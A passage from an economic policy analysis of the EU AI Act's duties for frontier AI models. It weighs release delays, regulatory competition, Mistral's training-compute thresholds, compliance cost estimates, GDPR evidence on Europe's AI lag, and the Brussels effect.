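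The domestic developer may still lose time abroad. It could sell there first and wait only at home, but this is hard for a developer that gives its models away, because people anywhere can download a model as soon as it is public. If Mistral had to delay an open model in Europe, it would in effect have to delay it everywhere, whereas an American company that runs its model on its own servers can release it country by country. A rule that treats all sellers alike may therefore do more harm to an open developer's exports.

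Domestic businesses are also worse off when the rule delays the leading model. If a new leading model appears every three months and always reaches them a month late, they use an older model than their competitors abroad for one month in three. A carmaker might hardly notice, but a company that sells software or defends computer networks might lose business. The threshold that exempts the domestic developer helps that developer most, but it leaves these businesses no better off than a rule that covers every developer. A government that cares about productivity, as Draghi did, should therefore not count a smaller gap between developers as a success in itself.

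The delay may also grow. If the developer can start its next model while it completes the safety tests, a rule that applies only to domestic companies leaves it 13 months behind. If the same staff have to finish the tests first, the developer loses another month with each model and is 16 months behind after four.

The one-month delay is an assumption here, not an estimate of the delay the AI Act causes, and the Act does not require developers to wait for approval. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives some idea of how much work a month might represent. In its model, a laboratory that puts half of its computing power into research takes 18 months to get from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. By its formula, cutting the research share to about 42% would extend this to 19 months. Even halving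 the share to 25% would add only about four months, because computing power keeps growing in the meantime. Paperwork alone is unlikely to use up that much computing power, though it can occupy staff whom a small company needs for research.

### How much safety a rule adds

A follower's government can reasonably object that slowing its own developer does little for safety. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms whose risk of a common disaster depends only on how far the more capable firm is ahead of safety research and institutions, so the follower adds no risk until it takes the lead. In one equilibrium, the leader pauses at a chosen distance above the safe level while the follower continues at full speed.

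On that assumption, a rule that binds only a lagging domestic developer burdens that developer for almost no benefit. This is a good argument against such a rule, but not against one that also covers the leader. The assumption is also more plausible for loss of control at the frontier than for misuse, because a weaker model can still help someone make a bomb if its developer has removed the safeguards or never added any.

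Gan also finds that one laboratory's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. When one laboratory slows to the pace that would be best for all, its rivals slow only part of the way. The laboratories in his model are equals, so a laboratory that is a year behind would presumably have even less effect by slowing down.

In Gan's main example, a common limit on research would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 4.1%. A rule that let laboratories race but made each devote a quarter of its computing power to safety would reduce it only to 53.6%. These figures are illustrations rather than forecasts, since the 75% comes from a scenario by another group, the AI Futures Project. The comparison is still useful because the AI Act requires testing and precautions but does not limit the speed of development. If Gan is right, such requirements can make a race less dangerous without ending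 it.

### Competition for mobile investment

Britain fears losing investment in a contest between governments for laboratories, data centres and staff, which economists call regulatory competition. Suppose a safety rule is worth 4 to each of two countries that adopts it, but a country that adopts it alone loses investment worth 6 to the other. Adopting the rule alone then leaves a country 2 worse off. If the other country adopts it, refusing brings 6, while adopting brings 4. Each country does better by refusing whatever the other does, so neither adopts the rule, although both would be better off if both did.

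If less investment would move, and a country that acted alone lost only 3, each country would instead gain from adopting the rule whatever the other did. The argument therefore depends on how many companies would leave. A country with no frontier laboratory has less to lose than Britain, which has Google DeepMind, but it may still worry about founders who have not yet decided where to start a company.

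In *Regulatory Races* (2016), Carruthers and Lamoreaux surveyed research on labour law, environmental protection, corporate governance and finance. They name two conditions for a regulatory race, that companies move across borders because of differences in regulation and that governments shape their rules to influence those moves. They found that both conditions hold only in rare circumstances. British ministers may well be shaping rules to influence where companies go, if the Labour source who spoke to *The Guardian* was right about their motives. But ministers have not shown that companies move because of differences in regulation, and a government can weaken a rule to prevent a departure that no company was planning.

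Swire, an American legal scholar, was more worried about environmental law, arguing that competition between American states would probably cause significant failures if the federal government repealed its minimum standards. His warning is relevant to frontier AI because no international law sets minimum standards for it. Competition can also reward good rules, and some scholars think companies incorporate in Delaware because its laws are efficient rather than lax. But that defence assumes that the people who choose the rules also bear the consequences. When a model developed in one country can cause harm in another, a government that counts only its own country's gains and losses will set too low a standard, even if no company moves.

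A rule that applies to what companies sell in a market, like the AI Act, gives them less reason to move than a rule that applies only to companies operating there. *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024), which models how users, developers and regulators influence one another, warns that companies may relocate to avoid especially burdensome rules. It also recommends modelling competition between regulatory blocs more explicitly.

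Governments should also be wary of what companies say about leaving. Lancieri points out in *AI regulation* that companies, like countries, can act strategically to protect their interests in the contest over AI rules. According to a Reuters report that Abiri cites, OpenAI's chief executive said in May 2023 that the company might leave the EU if its regulations were too strict. OpenAI signed the Code of Practice two years later.

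## What frontier rules cost a European developer

The AI Act's systemic-risk duties apply to very few European companies. Aleph Alpha has stopped competing to build large models, which leaves Mistral as the only European developer whose models are plausibly large enough to be covered. Mistral has not published the number that would show whether they are.

### Which European models reach the threshold

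Training computation is usually approximated as six operations per active parameter for each token. The model uses about two of these to make a prediction, and training uses about four more to work out how to correct it. The estimate includes only active parameters because a model may not use all its parameters at each step. Mistral Large 4 has 128 specialised sub-networks, called experts, but uses only four of them and a shared one at each step.

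When Mistral previewed the model in October 2026, Gerke, in *Large 4*, put its active parameters at about 49 billion. On that figure, it reaches the threshold at about 34 trillion tokens:

6 × 49 billion × 34 trillion ≈ 10^25 operations

Mistral now gives 52 billion active parameters, which lowers the figure to 32 trillion tokens. Its description of the model has no token count, so the calculation doesn't show whether the model is above or below that figure. The same is true of Mistral's other large models.

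| Model | Release | Active parameters | Tokens needed to reach 10^25 | Mistral's classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large 2 | July 2024 | 123 billion | 14 trillion | Retired before the duties began |
| Large 3 | December 2025 | 41 billion | 41 trillion | General-purpose AI model |
| Medium 3.5 | April 2026 | 128 billion | 13 trillion | General-purpose AI model |
| Large 4 | October 2026 | 49–52 billion | 32–34 trillion | Not stated |

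The research institute Epoch AI put Large 2 above the threshold, according to LexisNexis, but Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 2.0* (2024) gives the model's retirement date as 30 March 2025, four months before the duties began. If Tech Jack Solutions, a minor trade site, has the size of Medium 3.5 right, that model needs few tokens to reach the threshold because it uses all its parameters at every step. Yet Mistral AI's *Mistral Medium 3.0*, which covers the whole Medium 3 family, doesn't mention systemic risk, and neither does its *Mistral Large 3.0*. Mistral may have trained both models on fewer tokens than the table requires, or it may not label the upper tier in these lists.

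Mistral says it used 3,800 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips for Large 4. If each averaged 10^15 useful operations a second, a plausible rate for this generation, they would perform 10^25 operations in about a month. Later training also counts towards the threshold, and Mistral spent three weeks on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) after the preview alone. Large 4 is therefore more likely to be above the threshold than below it, although Mistral claims to need much less computation than its rivals for similar results.

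Large 4 would have needed well over 300 trillion tokens, or about ten months on the same chips, to reach California's threshold of 10^26. Schwab and colleagues placed Mistral below that threshold before Large 4 came out, and the new model probably doesn't change their conclusion.

Jack Clark (2024), a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* that the EU would end up regulating far more companies than it had planned. He associated the European threshold with training runs of about $10 million, a sum many companies had already spent, and the higher threshold with runs of about $100 million.

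The European Commission has not changed the threshold so far. Its guidelines describe training computation as an imperfect proxy for capability and leave room for another approach, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel. The Commission's Joint Research Centre has also been working on how to define and classify general-purpose models.

Companies that adapt someone else's model are far below the threshold for these duties, even if the original developer keeps its figures secret. Mayer Brown (2025), another law firm, explains that a company that doesn't know how much computation went into an ordinary general-purpose model can use a third of 10^23 operations as the limit for its own further training. For a model with as many active parameters as Large 4, that is about 110 billion tokens, far more than a company needs to teach a model its own products and documents.

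### The estimates in euros

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) contains the most detailed estimate for models. The group supports binding rules. It published the analysis just before the final trilogue and used it to argue for stricter duties than the negotiators were then discussing. It priced Parliament's draft, the most demanding version on the table. By its method, compliance for a model trained with 10^25 operations costs a little under €1 million:

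- about €483,000 for internal testing by five additional staff over four months, at San Francisco salaries;
- about €138,000 for outside evaluation, with experts at $3,000 a day and a 50% chance that the model fails and needs a second round;
- €360,000 for technical documentation and a quality management system.

The Future Society expected a developer to invest €234 million in such a model, so this cost came to 0.42% of the investment. The share was 1.34% for a model trained with a tenth of the computation and 0.07% for one trained with ten times as much. The Future Society called these costs "negligible".

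The percentage depends heavily on what counts as investment. The €234 million includes the full price of the chips and other hardware, which a developer can reuse for its next model. Clark's figure for a single training run, which the table converts at $1.15 to the euro, gives a very different percentage.

| What the developer spends on the model | Amount | Compliance as a share |
|---|---|---|
| All hardware, energy and a year's staff, as The Future Society counted | €234 million | 0.42% |
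| A $10 million training run and the same staff | €50 million | 2% |
| The training run alone | €9 million | 11% |

The middle row is probably the fairest, since a developer has to pay its researchers but doesn't use up its chips on one model. Two per cent is still a small burden, though it is nearly five times the published figure.

The estimate in euros has errors in both directions. San Francisco salaries are two to three times European ones, so Mistral would pay less for the same staff. But The Future Society assumed that the developer already employed people to provoke harmful behaviour in its models, and counted only the extra work. It also left out copyright, incident reports and protection against theft. Protection should cost an open developer little after it releases a model, because anyone can then download it.

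Industry has offered few numbers of its own. The most concrete comes from Mensch, who said Mistral can afford a compliance team of five. If the team had the same mix of lawyers and researchers that The Future Society assumed, it would cost about €1.45 million a year in San Francisco and perhaps €0.5–0.7 million in Europe. That is close to the 2023 estimate, although Mensch didn't say what else the company spends on compliance.

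Every published estimate either predates the July 2025 Code of Practice or concerns something else. The Code's signatories must by now know what following its safety chapter costs them, but none appears to have published a figure.

### Figures that belong to other rules

Other estimates give much higher percentages. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026), which argues for automating compliance, cites one estimate of up to €400,000 for some types of AI system and another of up to 17% of a system's total cost. The 17% figure was published in 2021, when the Commission's proposal covered applications and had no duties for models.

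Applying the 17 per cent figure to a frontier model would give a far too high estimate. Seventeen per cent of €234 million is about €40 million, roughly forty times what The Future Society found by adding up the work. A high-risk application may cost a few hundred thousand euros to develop, so a quality management system can easily take up a large part of its budget, but the same system is a minor expense for a company that trains a frontier model.

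The same caution applies to the Commission's 2021 impact assessment. For one high-risk system, it estimated the cost of technical documentation at roughly €20,000–30,000 and of a quality management system at about €330,000. The Future Society used these figures in its own estimate, reasoning that models are more complex but that Parliament's draft had less strict paperwork requirements. More than a third of its total for a model at the threshold therefore comes from figures for applications rather than models.

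### Why the same bill weighs more on a small company

Suppose compliance costs every frontier developer €5 million a year, several times The Future Society's estimate for one model. A company with €400 million in revenue would spend 1.25% of it on compliance, while a company with €40 billion would spend 0.0125%. If both had a 10% profit margin, compliance would cost the smaller company 12.5% of its profit and the larger one 0.125%.

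This is the strongest part of Mistral's case against model rules. The low overall estimates don't refute it, because a cost can be small for the industry and still give the largest companies an advantage. But that advantage is modest compared with the others Mistral's rivals have. €5 million is less than 0.2% of the €3 billion Mistral raised in September 2026. Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique* reports that Mistral trained Large 4 on about 4,000 chips, while its co-founder Guillaume Lample estimated that the largest competitors use between several hundred thousand and a million.

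The cost would be harder for a new company to bear. If it could reach the threshold with a $10 million training run, as Clark's figure implies, it might have to comply before it had any revenue. The burden will also grow relative to training costs as computation gets cheaper, because lawyers' and testers' wages won't fall with the price of chips. The Commission therefore has a good reason to raise the threshold as training costs fall.

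Costs also depend on how many models a developer has, since each may need its own tests. The Commission is fairly generous in treating different stages of a model's development as one model, so Mistral's October preview and the version it released three weeks later should not count twice.

### Uncertainty and delay

Legal uncertainty may cost Mistral more than testing does. Mistral's documents do not show how Large 4 is classified under the Act. Anyone who wants to offer the model as a service also needs a separate commercial licence from Mistral, so Large 4 probably doesn't qualify for the Act's open-source exemptions, in which case Mistral would have to provide the documentation even if the model were below the threshold.

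If Large 4 is above the threshold, Mistral can still argue that the model doesn't match the most advanced ones. Quinn Emanuel adds that Mistral could instead argue that the model does match them but poses no systemic risk. The first argument looks good if the comparison is about general ability. Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* lists five Chinese open models that beat the preview on Artificial Analysis' main index.

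Both arguments are weakest on cyber security. The preview scored 81.7% on one test of finding and exploiting software flaws, which Mistral called the highest score of any model. Leading closed models scored close to zero because they declined some of the tasks, so the result doesn't prove that Large 4 is more capable. But Mistral concedes that the model could make real attacks easier, and it will struggle to persuade the Commission that a model it advertises as a frontier model for cyber security is too weak to be dangerous.

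The launch of Large 4 also gives some evidence about delay. Mistral opened a monitored preview on 6 October, let selected security companies and public authorities test the model's cyber abilities more deeply, and released the weights on 29 October. The three weeks between preview and release are close to the one-month delay that a strict rule might cause, but testing may not have delayed the model at all, because Mistral was still training it during that time. Lample blamed the company's slow releases on a lack of computing power, including the wait between raising money and receiving chips.

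Precautions after a bad test result would cause a more serious delay. According to Mondaq, guidance on systemic risk suggests measures such as staged access, vetting users and limits on publishing a model's parameters. OpenAI or Anthropic can restrict access and still sell the model to approved customers. Mistral promises customers a model that they own and nobody can take away, so a limit on publication would remove much of the reason to choose it. No cost estimate includes this possibility. The risk to Mistral's business is real, but it arises only if the model is dangerous enough to need such a limit, which is also when the public has the strongest interest in the rule.

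### Copyright and disclosure

There is no public estimate of what the copyright duties cost either. A policy is cheap to write, but respecting opt-outs may mean filtering enormous datasets or doing without useful text. The resulting loss in model quality is hard to measure, and developers have little reason to tell rights holders which works they most want.

Stanford CRFM (2023), a research centre on foundation models, argued that transparency duties could come "at minimal marginal compliance cost". The centre was defending its own proposal for the Act, and it meant the cost of preparing the information, not the risk that rivals would learn business secrets from it, which was Mensch's worry. The Act limits that risk, since only the summary of training content has to be public. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice-president for science, attributes much of the company's progress to its own reinforcement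 learning techniques, which the summary need not reveal.

The work needed for disclosure also depends on how much a developer already discloses. Techzine reported in 2023 that Aleph Alpha's model scored 5 out of 48 on a test against Parliament's draft, while BLOOM, an open research model, scored 36. BLOOM's developers had no trade secrets to protect, so much of the difference may reflect willingness to publish rather than expense.

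Mistral still discloses little about its training data. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* gave it no points for identifying the main sources of user data in its training, and the European Open Source AI Index found no information on the data behind Large 3. The index may have missed a documentation file that Mistral offers for Large 3, so these findings don't prove a breach. But they suggest that the rules have not yet forced the company to reveal much.

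### Whether compliance brings in business

The Future Society argued that compliance is partly an investment because it improves a developer's reputation and access to business customers. It offered no sales data to support this, and its estimate gave the benefit no value. Lample said that some of Mistral's customers had trouble getting access to closed models for cyber defence, and that Mistral could give them a model to use without limits. This points to a different attraction, control over the model, which these customers would value with or without the AI Act.

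Investors have continued to fund Mistral under the rules. Samsung led its September 2026 funding round, which valued the company at more than €21 billion, up from €11.7 billion a year earlier. The duties for models applied throughout that year, but the rise doesn't show that they helped, since AI companies elsewhere were also attracting a great deal of money.

Public contracts are a more promising source of gains, because a government can require compliance from every bidder. Mistral's January 2026 agreement with the French armed forces ministry is poor evidence that buyers reward compliance, because the AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes and France had obvious reasons to prefer a French supplier. Contracts with civilian buyers such as hospitals and tax offices would be a better test. If these buyers preferred models whose developers had passed independent evaluation,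 Mistral could recover part of its costs, but so could Google and OpenAI, which have signed the same Code.

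## Whether regulation explains Europe's lag

A law can do economic harm that doesn't appear in a compliance budget. Investors may back fewer companies, some founders may never start one, and customers may stay with large suppliers because they seem safer. Economists have looked for these effects mainly in the GDPR, the privacy law that took effect in May 2018, because they have years of data on it. They found real harm to young companies, but too little to account for most of Europe's lag in AI. The duties for frontier models came too late to have caused the lag.

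### Investment in start-ups

The best-known study, *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018), compares changes in venture investment in the EU and the United States. If EU investment fell relative to American investment when the GDPR took effect, and nothing else affected the two differently at that time, the law is the likely cause. The study first examined about 21,700 funding deals between July 2017 and September 2018. Relative to the United States, the number of deals per week in the EU fell 17.6% after the law took effect, and the average amount raised per deal fell 39.6%.

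Four months is a short time to judge a law, but the published version of the study covers a longer period, from January 2014 to April 2019. It estimates that the number of monthly tech venture deals fell by 26.1% after GDPR, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), a summary by the journal's publisher. The fall was about 30% for companies up to three years old and 31% for those that depend more on data. A comparison with the rest of the world gave similar results, so an American boom probably doesn't explain the difference. The effect was largest in the first six months and partly lasted through the next six, but the data end too early to show whether investment recovered.

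Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, used a stricter design that compared industries more and less exposed to data rules in both Europe and the United States. This controls for anything that affected all European start-ups equally. In the more exposed European industries, funding rounds with American investors and no EU participation fell by 19.2% in relative terms. American investors also led fewer rounds. A lead investor evaluates the company and organises its financing, so a start-up without one may lose expertise as well as money.

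### The missing apps

The most dramatic estimate comes from *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022), which tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. It concluded that the GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps and halved the entry of new ones. Its model of the market implies that consumers lost about a third of the benefit they got from apps.

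Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google had removed many of these apps itself. Google was clearing out outdated apps and apps without a privacy policy at about the same time. Its store lost 116,654 apps in one day, more than a month before the GDPR took effect. Apple's store lost only about a tenth of its apps in the quarters after the law took effect, roughly as many as in the period before.

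Apple's store is an imperfect comparison, because the GDPR applied there too and an annual fee had already driven out many abandoned apps. Still, it isn't safe to attribute the loss of a third of Google's apps to the law. Google's stricter reviews could also explain part of the fall in new apps. The Oxford researchers accept that the GDPR may have made some apps unviable, but they don't think the study measured how many.

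### The price of data and the advantage of large suppliers

*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) uses a large cloud provider's records to compare tens of thousands of EU and American firms, both ordinary companies and start-ups, from 2015 to 2021. Two years after the GDPR took effect, EU firms stored 26% less data than similar American firms and did 15% less computing.

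Demirer and colleagues estimated from these changes that the law had made data 22% more expensive. Total production costs rose by only 0.1% to 0.6%, depending on the industry, because data makes up 23% of what firms spend on data and computing, and most firms spend far more on other things, such as wages. The added costs still came to €18.1 billion a year across the industries studied. Larger firms had smaller increases. The estimate leaves out multinationals, any loss of innovation and the benefits of privacy.

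Large suppliers gained from the GDPR in another way. Websites buy tools for advertising and other functions from outside companies. *Privacy and Market Concentration*, by Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, examines how more than 27,000 websites changed their use of these suppliers. In the week after the GDPR took effect, the sites used 15% fewer suppliers for EU visitors, and the market became 17% more concentrated, with Google and Facebook gaining share. The change had disappeared overall by the end of 2018 but persisted in advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely.

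### From privacy law to frontier rules

The GDPR affects more than 20 million firms, since nearly every company keeps data about customers or staff. The AI Act's duties for models apply to far fewer, and its systemic-risk duties plausibly apply to only one European company. Duties that most start-ups will never have are unlikely to reduce venture deals across the technology sector by a quarter. The GDPR also made data, a basic input, more expensive, whereas the systemic-risk duties mainly add testing, security and reporting to model development. The GDPR studies are therefore better evidence about the AI Act's high-risk rules, which affect many ordinary firms and which the EU has already postponed, than about its duties for models.

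Some of the GDPR's harm could still recur under the AI Act. Investment in consumer start-ups fell after the EU adopted the GDPR in 2016, two years before it became enforceable. AI investors may likewise have reacted while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, and a study that began in August 2025 would miss that reaction. A small business worried about its legal position might also choose Google's model over Mistral's, much as websites kept Google's tools under the GDPR.

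The AI Act compares favourably with the GDPR in other respects. According to INFORMS, investors were probably reluctant partly because they were unsure how different national authorities would enforce the GDPR. Model developers have less reason to worry about this under the AI Act because the AI Office supervises them for the whole EU.

The GDPR also governs AI directly when training data contain personal information. American developers, including Mistral's main rivals, must comply with it when they serve Europeans. But they can launch in the United States first and earn money there while they resolve any problems in Europe.

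### Early evidence on the AI Act

*Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?* (Tomić and Dragičević, 2026) uses patent applications to look for harm to innovation. Applications for core AI technology from the EU were 98% higher in 2021 than their 2016–2020 average, compared with a rise of 79% in the United States. These figures are weak evidence about the effect of frontier rules. The Commission proposed the AI Act only in April 2021, the proposal included no duties for models, and much of the research behind that year's applications was older. Frontier developers also keep many of their methods secret instead of patenting them.

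*Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation* (2026), an International Monetary Fund study, examines share prices at the time of the same proposal. It finds that firms with a large EU presence and fast AI hiring earned higher returns than others. Investors apparently considered experience with EU rules an asset. That helps established European companies but not founders without such experience.

Surveys give a less favourable picture. A third of European developers at small technology companies said they had removed or downgraded features to comply with requirements, while 60% had not, according to Semafor's *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds*. The main reasons were data handling and safety checks, so privacy law probably accounts for some of these changes. The percentages also don't distinguish features that were useful to customers from those the rules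 were meant to prevent.

### Bradford's argument and the deeper causes

According to *Do Digital Regulations Hinder Innovation?* in The Regulatory Review, Vance told Europeans at the Paris summit that their regulations had made them "late to the race". The legal scholar Bradford (2024) argues instead, in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*, that American companies lead because of features of the US legal system and technology industry that are more fundamental than regulation and that the EU has not managed to replicate.

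Draghi's report named scarce capital, divided markets, expensive electricity and the loss of skilled graduates among the causes of Europe's lag. Bankruptcy law is another, because a founder who could spend years paying off a failed company's debts has good reason to choose a safer career. These causes reinforce one another. A country with few successful technology companies has fewer experienced founders to start the next ones and fewer investors who made their fortunes in technology.

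Tomić and Dragičević compared 33 countries from 2005 to 2023 to estimate how much such causes contribute to the gap between the EU and the United States in research and development (R&D) spending as a share of GDP. The shares of the gap they attribute to each cause add up to more than 100% because the causes overlap.

| Factor | Share of the R&D gap |
|---|---|
| Fragmented capital markets | 51% |
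| Smaller high-tech sector | 48% |
| Public spending on R&D | 34% |
| Less venture capital | 12% |
| Less integrated markets | 8% |
| Stricter regulation | 1.7%, statistically indistinguishable from zero |

The gap grew steadily from 0.82% of GDP in 2005 to 1.40% in 2023, and did not widen faster when the EU adopted any of the laws studied.

The figure for regulation is probably too low. It relies on a general index of product market regulation, which is a poor measure of privacy or AI law. The calculation also treats venture capital and the size of the high-tech sector as separate causes. If the GDPR discourages investment in start-ups, as Jia and colleagues found, part of its effect would appear in the table under venture capital. Even so, the figure would have to be far too low for regulation to explain about as much of the lag as capital markets do.

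Tomić and Dragičević's evidence against a European brain drain is weaker. In 2022, EU applicants filed about 98 AI patents for inventions made in the United States, while American applicants filed about 77 for inventions made in the EU. But a French researcher who moves to California and joins Google counts as an American inventor, so the figures don't capture researchers who have already left Europe.

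Bradford is right that regulation is not the main cause of Europe's lag, but the venture studies show that it still does harm. Regulation is also partly connected to the deeper causes, since differences between national rules help keep European markets divided.

*Designing Innovation-Friendly Regulation* (Meyers and de Streel, 2026), a CERRE paper supported by Amazon and Microsoft among others, argues that the effect of regulation depends on a law's design. Its best example of success is GSM, a mobile phone standard developed in Europe with the help of Nokia and Ericsson. The EU made it mandatory, and the two companies became world leaders in network equipment. The GDPR, by contrast, did not create the thriving privacy technology industry that legislators wanted. The systemic-risk duties are unlikely to repeat GSM's success, because they don't favour a technology in which European companies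 already have an advantage.

### How old the gap is

Europe was already far behind before it had any rules for AI models, so those rules can't have created the gap, though they may have widened it since. Germany invested $7 billion in AI between 2013 and 2022, compared with $250 billion in the United States, according to *An Analysis of European Data and AI Regulations for Automotive Organizations* (2024). Per person, the American figure was about nine times as high. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, three months before the European Parliament voted for duties on foundation models and more than two years before any such duties applied.

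The GDPR is old enough to have contributed to Europe's lag, but a rough calculation suggests its effect was limited. Draghi put AI venture capital in 2023 at about $8 billion in the EU and $68 billion in the United States. If the GDPR was still reducing European investment by 26.1%, the published estimate for the number of deals, Europe would have had about $11 billion without it, less than a sixth of the American total. If the much larger effects in the 2018 draft had lasted, the figure would have been about $16 billion, still less than a quarter. The loss could be larger if start-ups that failed to find funding in 2018 would have produced founders and investors active in 2023.

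European investors have recently put more money into fewer companies. Funds based in the EU invested $6.8 billion in local AI companies in 2025, up 83.3%, while the number of deals fell from 438 to 392, according to S&P Global (2026). The average deal therefore doubled to about $17 million. This could mean that new founders find it harder to raise money, as Mensch fears, but AI companies also need more capital than they used to.

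Europe still commits a smaller share of its venture capital to AI than the world does. HumanXAI (2026), a minor website, puts Europe's share at 27% in 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. The worldwide share is nearly half, according to the European Commission's *Funding the AI Economy* (2025).

The gap in computing power is at least as wide. The United States has roughly three-quarters of the world's computing power for frontier AI, according to The Recursive's opinion article *You can’t regulate your way to AI sovereignty*. The AI Act doesn't limit how many chips a European company may buy, so its model rules are unlikely to have caused this shortage. Money and electricity constrain computing power much more directly.

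### Britain without a frontier law

Britain left the EU before the Commission proposed the AI Act, and it still has no frontier AI law of its own. Yet no independent British company has reached the frontier since Google bought DeepMind in 2014. One might expect Britain to have done better if such laws were Europe's main handicap.

Britain's own lag is weak evidence that the AI Act is harmless, because Britain shares many of the EU's other disadvantages. It has expensive electricity and less capital than the United States, and it kept the GDPR's rules after Brexit. Jia and colleagues counted British start-ups among those affected by the GDPR. Leaving the single market also made it harder for British companies to sell in Europe, and Google DeepMind employs many of the researchers who might otherwise have founded a rival. A British developer that sold its models in the EU would have to follow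 the AI Act anyway.

Frontier developers are also so rare that most countries have none, whatever their laws. The other non-EU countries that Schwab and colleagues examined impose no binding duty to evaluate models either, and none clearly has a frontier developer. Lacking a frontier law is evidently not enough to produce a frontier developer. Britain's experience can't show whether such a law makes success less likely.

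### Mistral's growth since the Act

Mistral's valuation rose from about $2 billion when negotiators agreed on the AI Act to €5.8 billion in 2024, and to more than €21 billion by September 2026. The American fund Lightspeed led its first financing, despite the wider retreat of American lead investors after the GDPR. Mistral has borrowed $830 million from seven banks for a data centre near Paris with 13,800 Nvidia chips, according to HumanXAI. That is more than three times as many as it used to train Large 4.

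Revenue would be a better test, because valuations have risen with investors' enthusiasm for AI in general. But Mistral had not disclosed its revenue as of January 2025, according to Fortune, so there is no official baseline for measuring its sales growth under the Act. OpenAI was already worth about 26 times as much as Mistral at that time, and Anthropic about ten times as much, though the model duties did not yet apply. Xavier Niel, a French telecoms billionaire, gave a reason unrelated to law, saying that the French are good at technology but not always at selling it.

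Mistral's success can't show how fast it would have grown without the Act, or how many other companies might have joined it.

### Products delayed or withheld in Europe

Technology executives often point to products that Europeans received late or not at all. Tomić and Dragičević mention complaints by X, Meta and Apple. The best-known cases involve laws other than the AI Act:

| Product | What happened | Law |
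|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | OpenAI blocked access in Italy for about four weeks in spring 2023, after an order from the Italian privacy regulator | GDPR |
| Grok, the chatbot on X | X restricted the use of Europeans' posts for training in 2024 | GDPR |
| Meta's models for both images and text | Meta withheld them from the EU in 2024, complaining of unpredictable regulation | Mainly the GDPR, because of doubts about training on Europeans' data |
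| Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features | Apple delayed its release on iPhones in the EU until spring 2025 | Digital Markets Act, which requires Apple to open its devices to rivals' products |

These delays all happened before the AI Act's duties for models applied, so those duties did not cause them. In Italy a regulator issued an order, but Apple and Meta chose to hold products back. They may have been responding to real legal risk, pressuring the EU to relax its rules, or both.

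All four products came from American companies, so the delays hurt European users more than European developers. Mistral may have gained a little from the weaker competition. A government that wants its businesses to get new AI tools on time has good reason to worry about such delays, but exempting frontier developers from safety testing would not have prevented any of them.

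## Whether market access gives regulators power over foreign developers

Apple and Meta responded to European law by holding products back. A foreign company can also comply only in Europe, or change its practices everywhere because one standard is cheaper than several. In the last case, EU rules affect people outside the EU, which Bradford named the Brussels effect. Supporters' case for frontier rules depends on at least a weak version of this effect. If developers only write extra documents for Europe, customers and regulators learn more, but the models don't become safer.

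Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung applied the idea to AI in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), when the AI Act was still a draft. They distinguished a de facto effect, in which companies follow EU rules abroad, from a de jure effect, in which other governments copy them. They thought both were likely for parts of the Act. The de facto effect depends on five conditions: a large market, a capable regulator, strict rules, companies that can't easily leave, and a product that is costly to vary by market.

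### How frontier models meet the conditions

The EU easily meets the first condition, with about 450 million people under a single AI law. Size matters because a company weighs the sales it would lose by leaving against the cost of complying. The Future Society put that cost at about €1 million for a model at the Act's threshold, so even a developer with modest European sales has good reason to stay. But when computing power is scarce, a developer that could sell all its capacity in America or Asia would lose little by leaving Europe, at least for a while.

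The EU's rules are also strict by international standards. Schwab and colleagues found that only the EU has economy-wide binding law in all four areas they studied: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. But strict rules change little for companies that already face similar ones, and California's law covers some of the same areas.

A developer can't escape the Act by moving its headquarters, a point Virkkunen stressed in Dublin in October 2026 (ECO, *Bruxelas quer controlar riscos da IA sem perder terreno*, 2026). But it can keep a model off the European market by delaying its release there or using it only inside the company. The developer keeps its existing European sales either way, so a threat to delay is more credible than a threat to leave.

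### Whether a developer can keep a separate European version

The fifth condition is the most disputed. Schwab and colleagues describe an argument by Christoph (2026) that AI rules spread less easily than the GDPR did. Companies complied with the GDPR by rebuilding the systems that store and process data, and then had no reason to maintain weaker ones elsewhere. An AI developer can keep the same model in every market and change only its documentation, and a second set of documents costs very little compared with training. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, whose developers may have to change the model itself, but only if the EU specifies its requirements early enough.

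Iradukunda had argued the opposite in 2025, saying that signatories would in practice follow the Code of Practice everywhere because its safety measures apply to models throughout and adapting a model for each market would be expensive.

Each argument fits some of the AI Act's duties and precautions better than others:

| Measure | Can a developer limit it to Europe? |
|---|---|
| Documents for authorities and customers | Yes, at little cost |
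| Filters, checks on users and limits on access | Usually, because they sit around the model |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | Hardly, because the results describe the same model everywhere |
| Training a model to refuse dangerous requests | Only by keeping two versions of the model |
| Protecting the parameters against theft | Hardly, because a thief can copy them from any place that stores them |

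A developer that discovers a dangerous ability while testing a model for the EU could restrict that ability only for European users. But it would then be knowingly selling a dangerous model to everyone else, and few companies would want to explain that after an accident.

Whether a developer applies a European precaution worldwide also depends on how much it would cost. If the precaution would cost €200 million a year in lost sales outside Europe, and a second version of the model costs €50 million a year to maintain, the developer saves €150 million a year by keeping two versions. If the precaution would cost only €20 million a year, applying it everywhere is cheaper. The Brussels effect is therefore least likely for the precautions that would slow developers down most.

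### The companies that signed the Code

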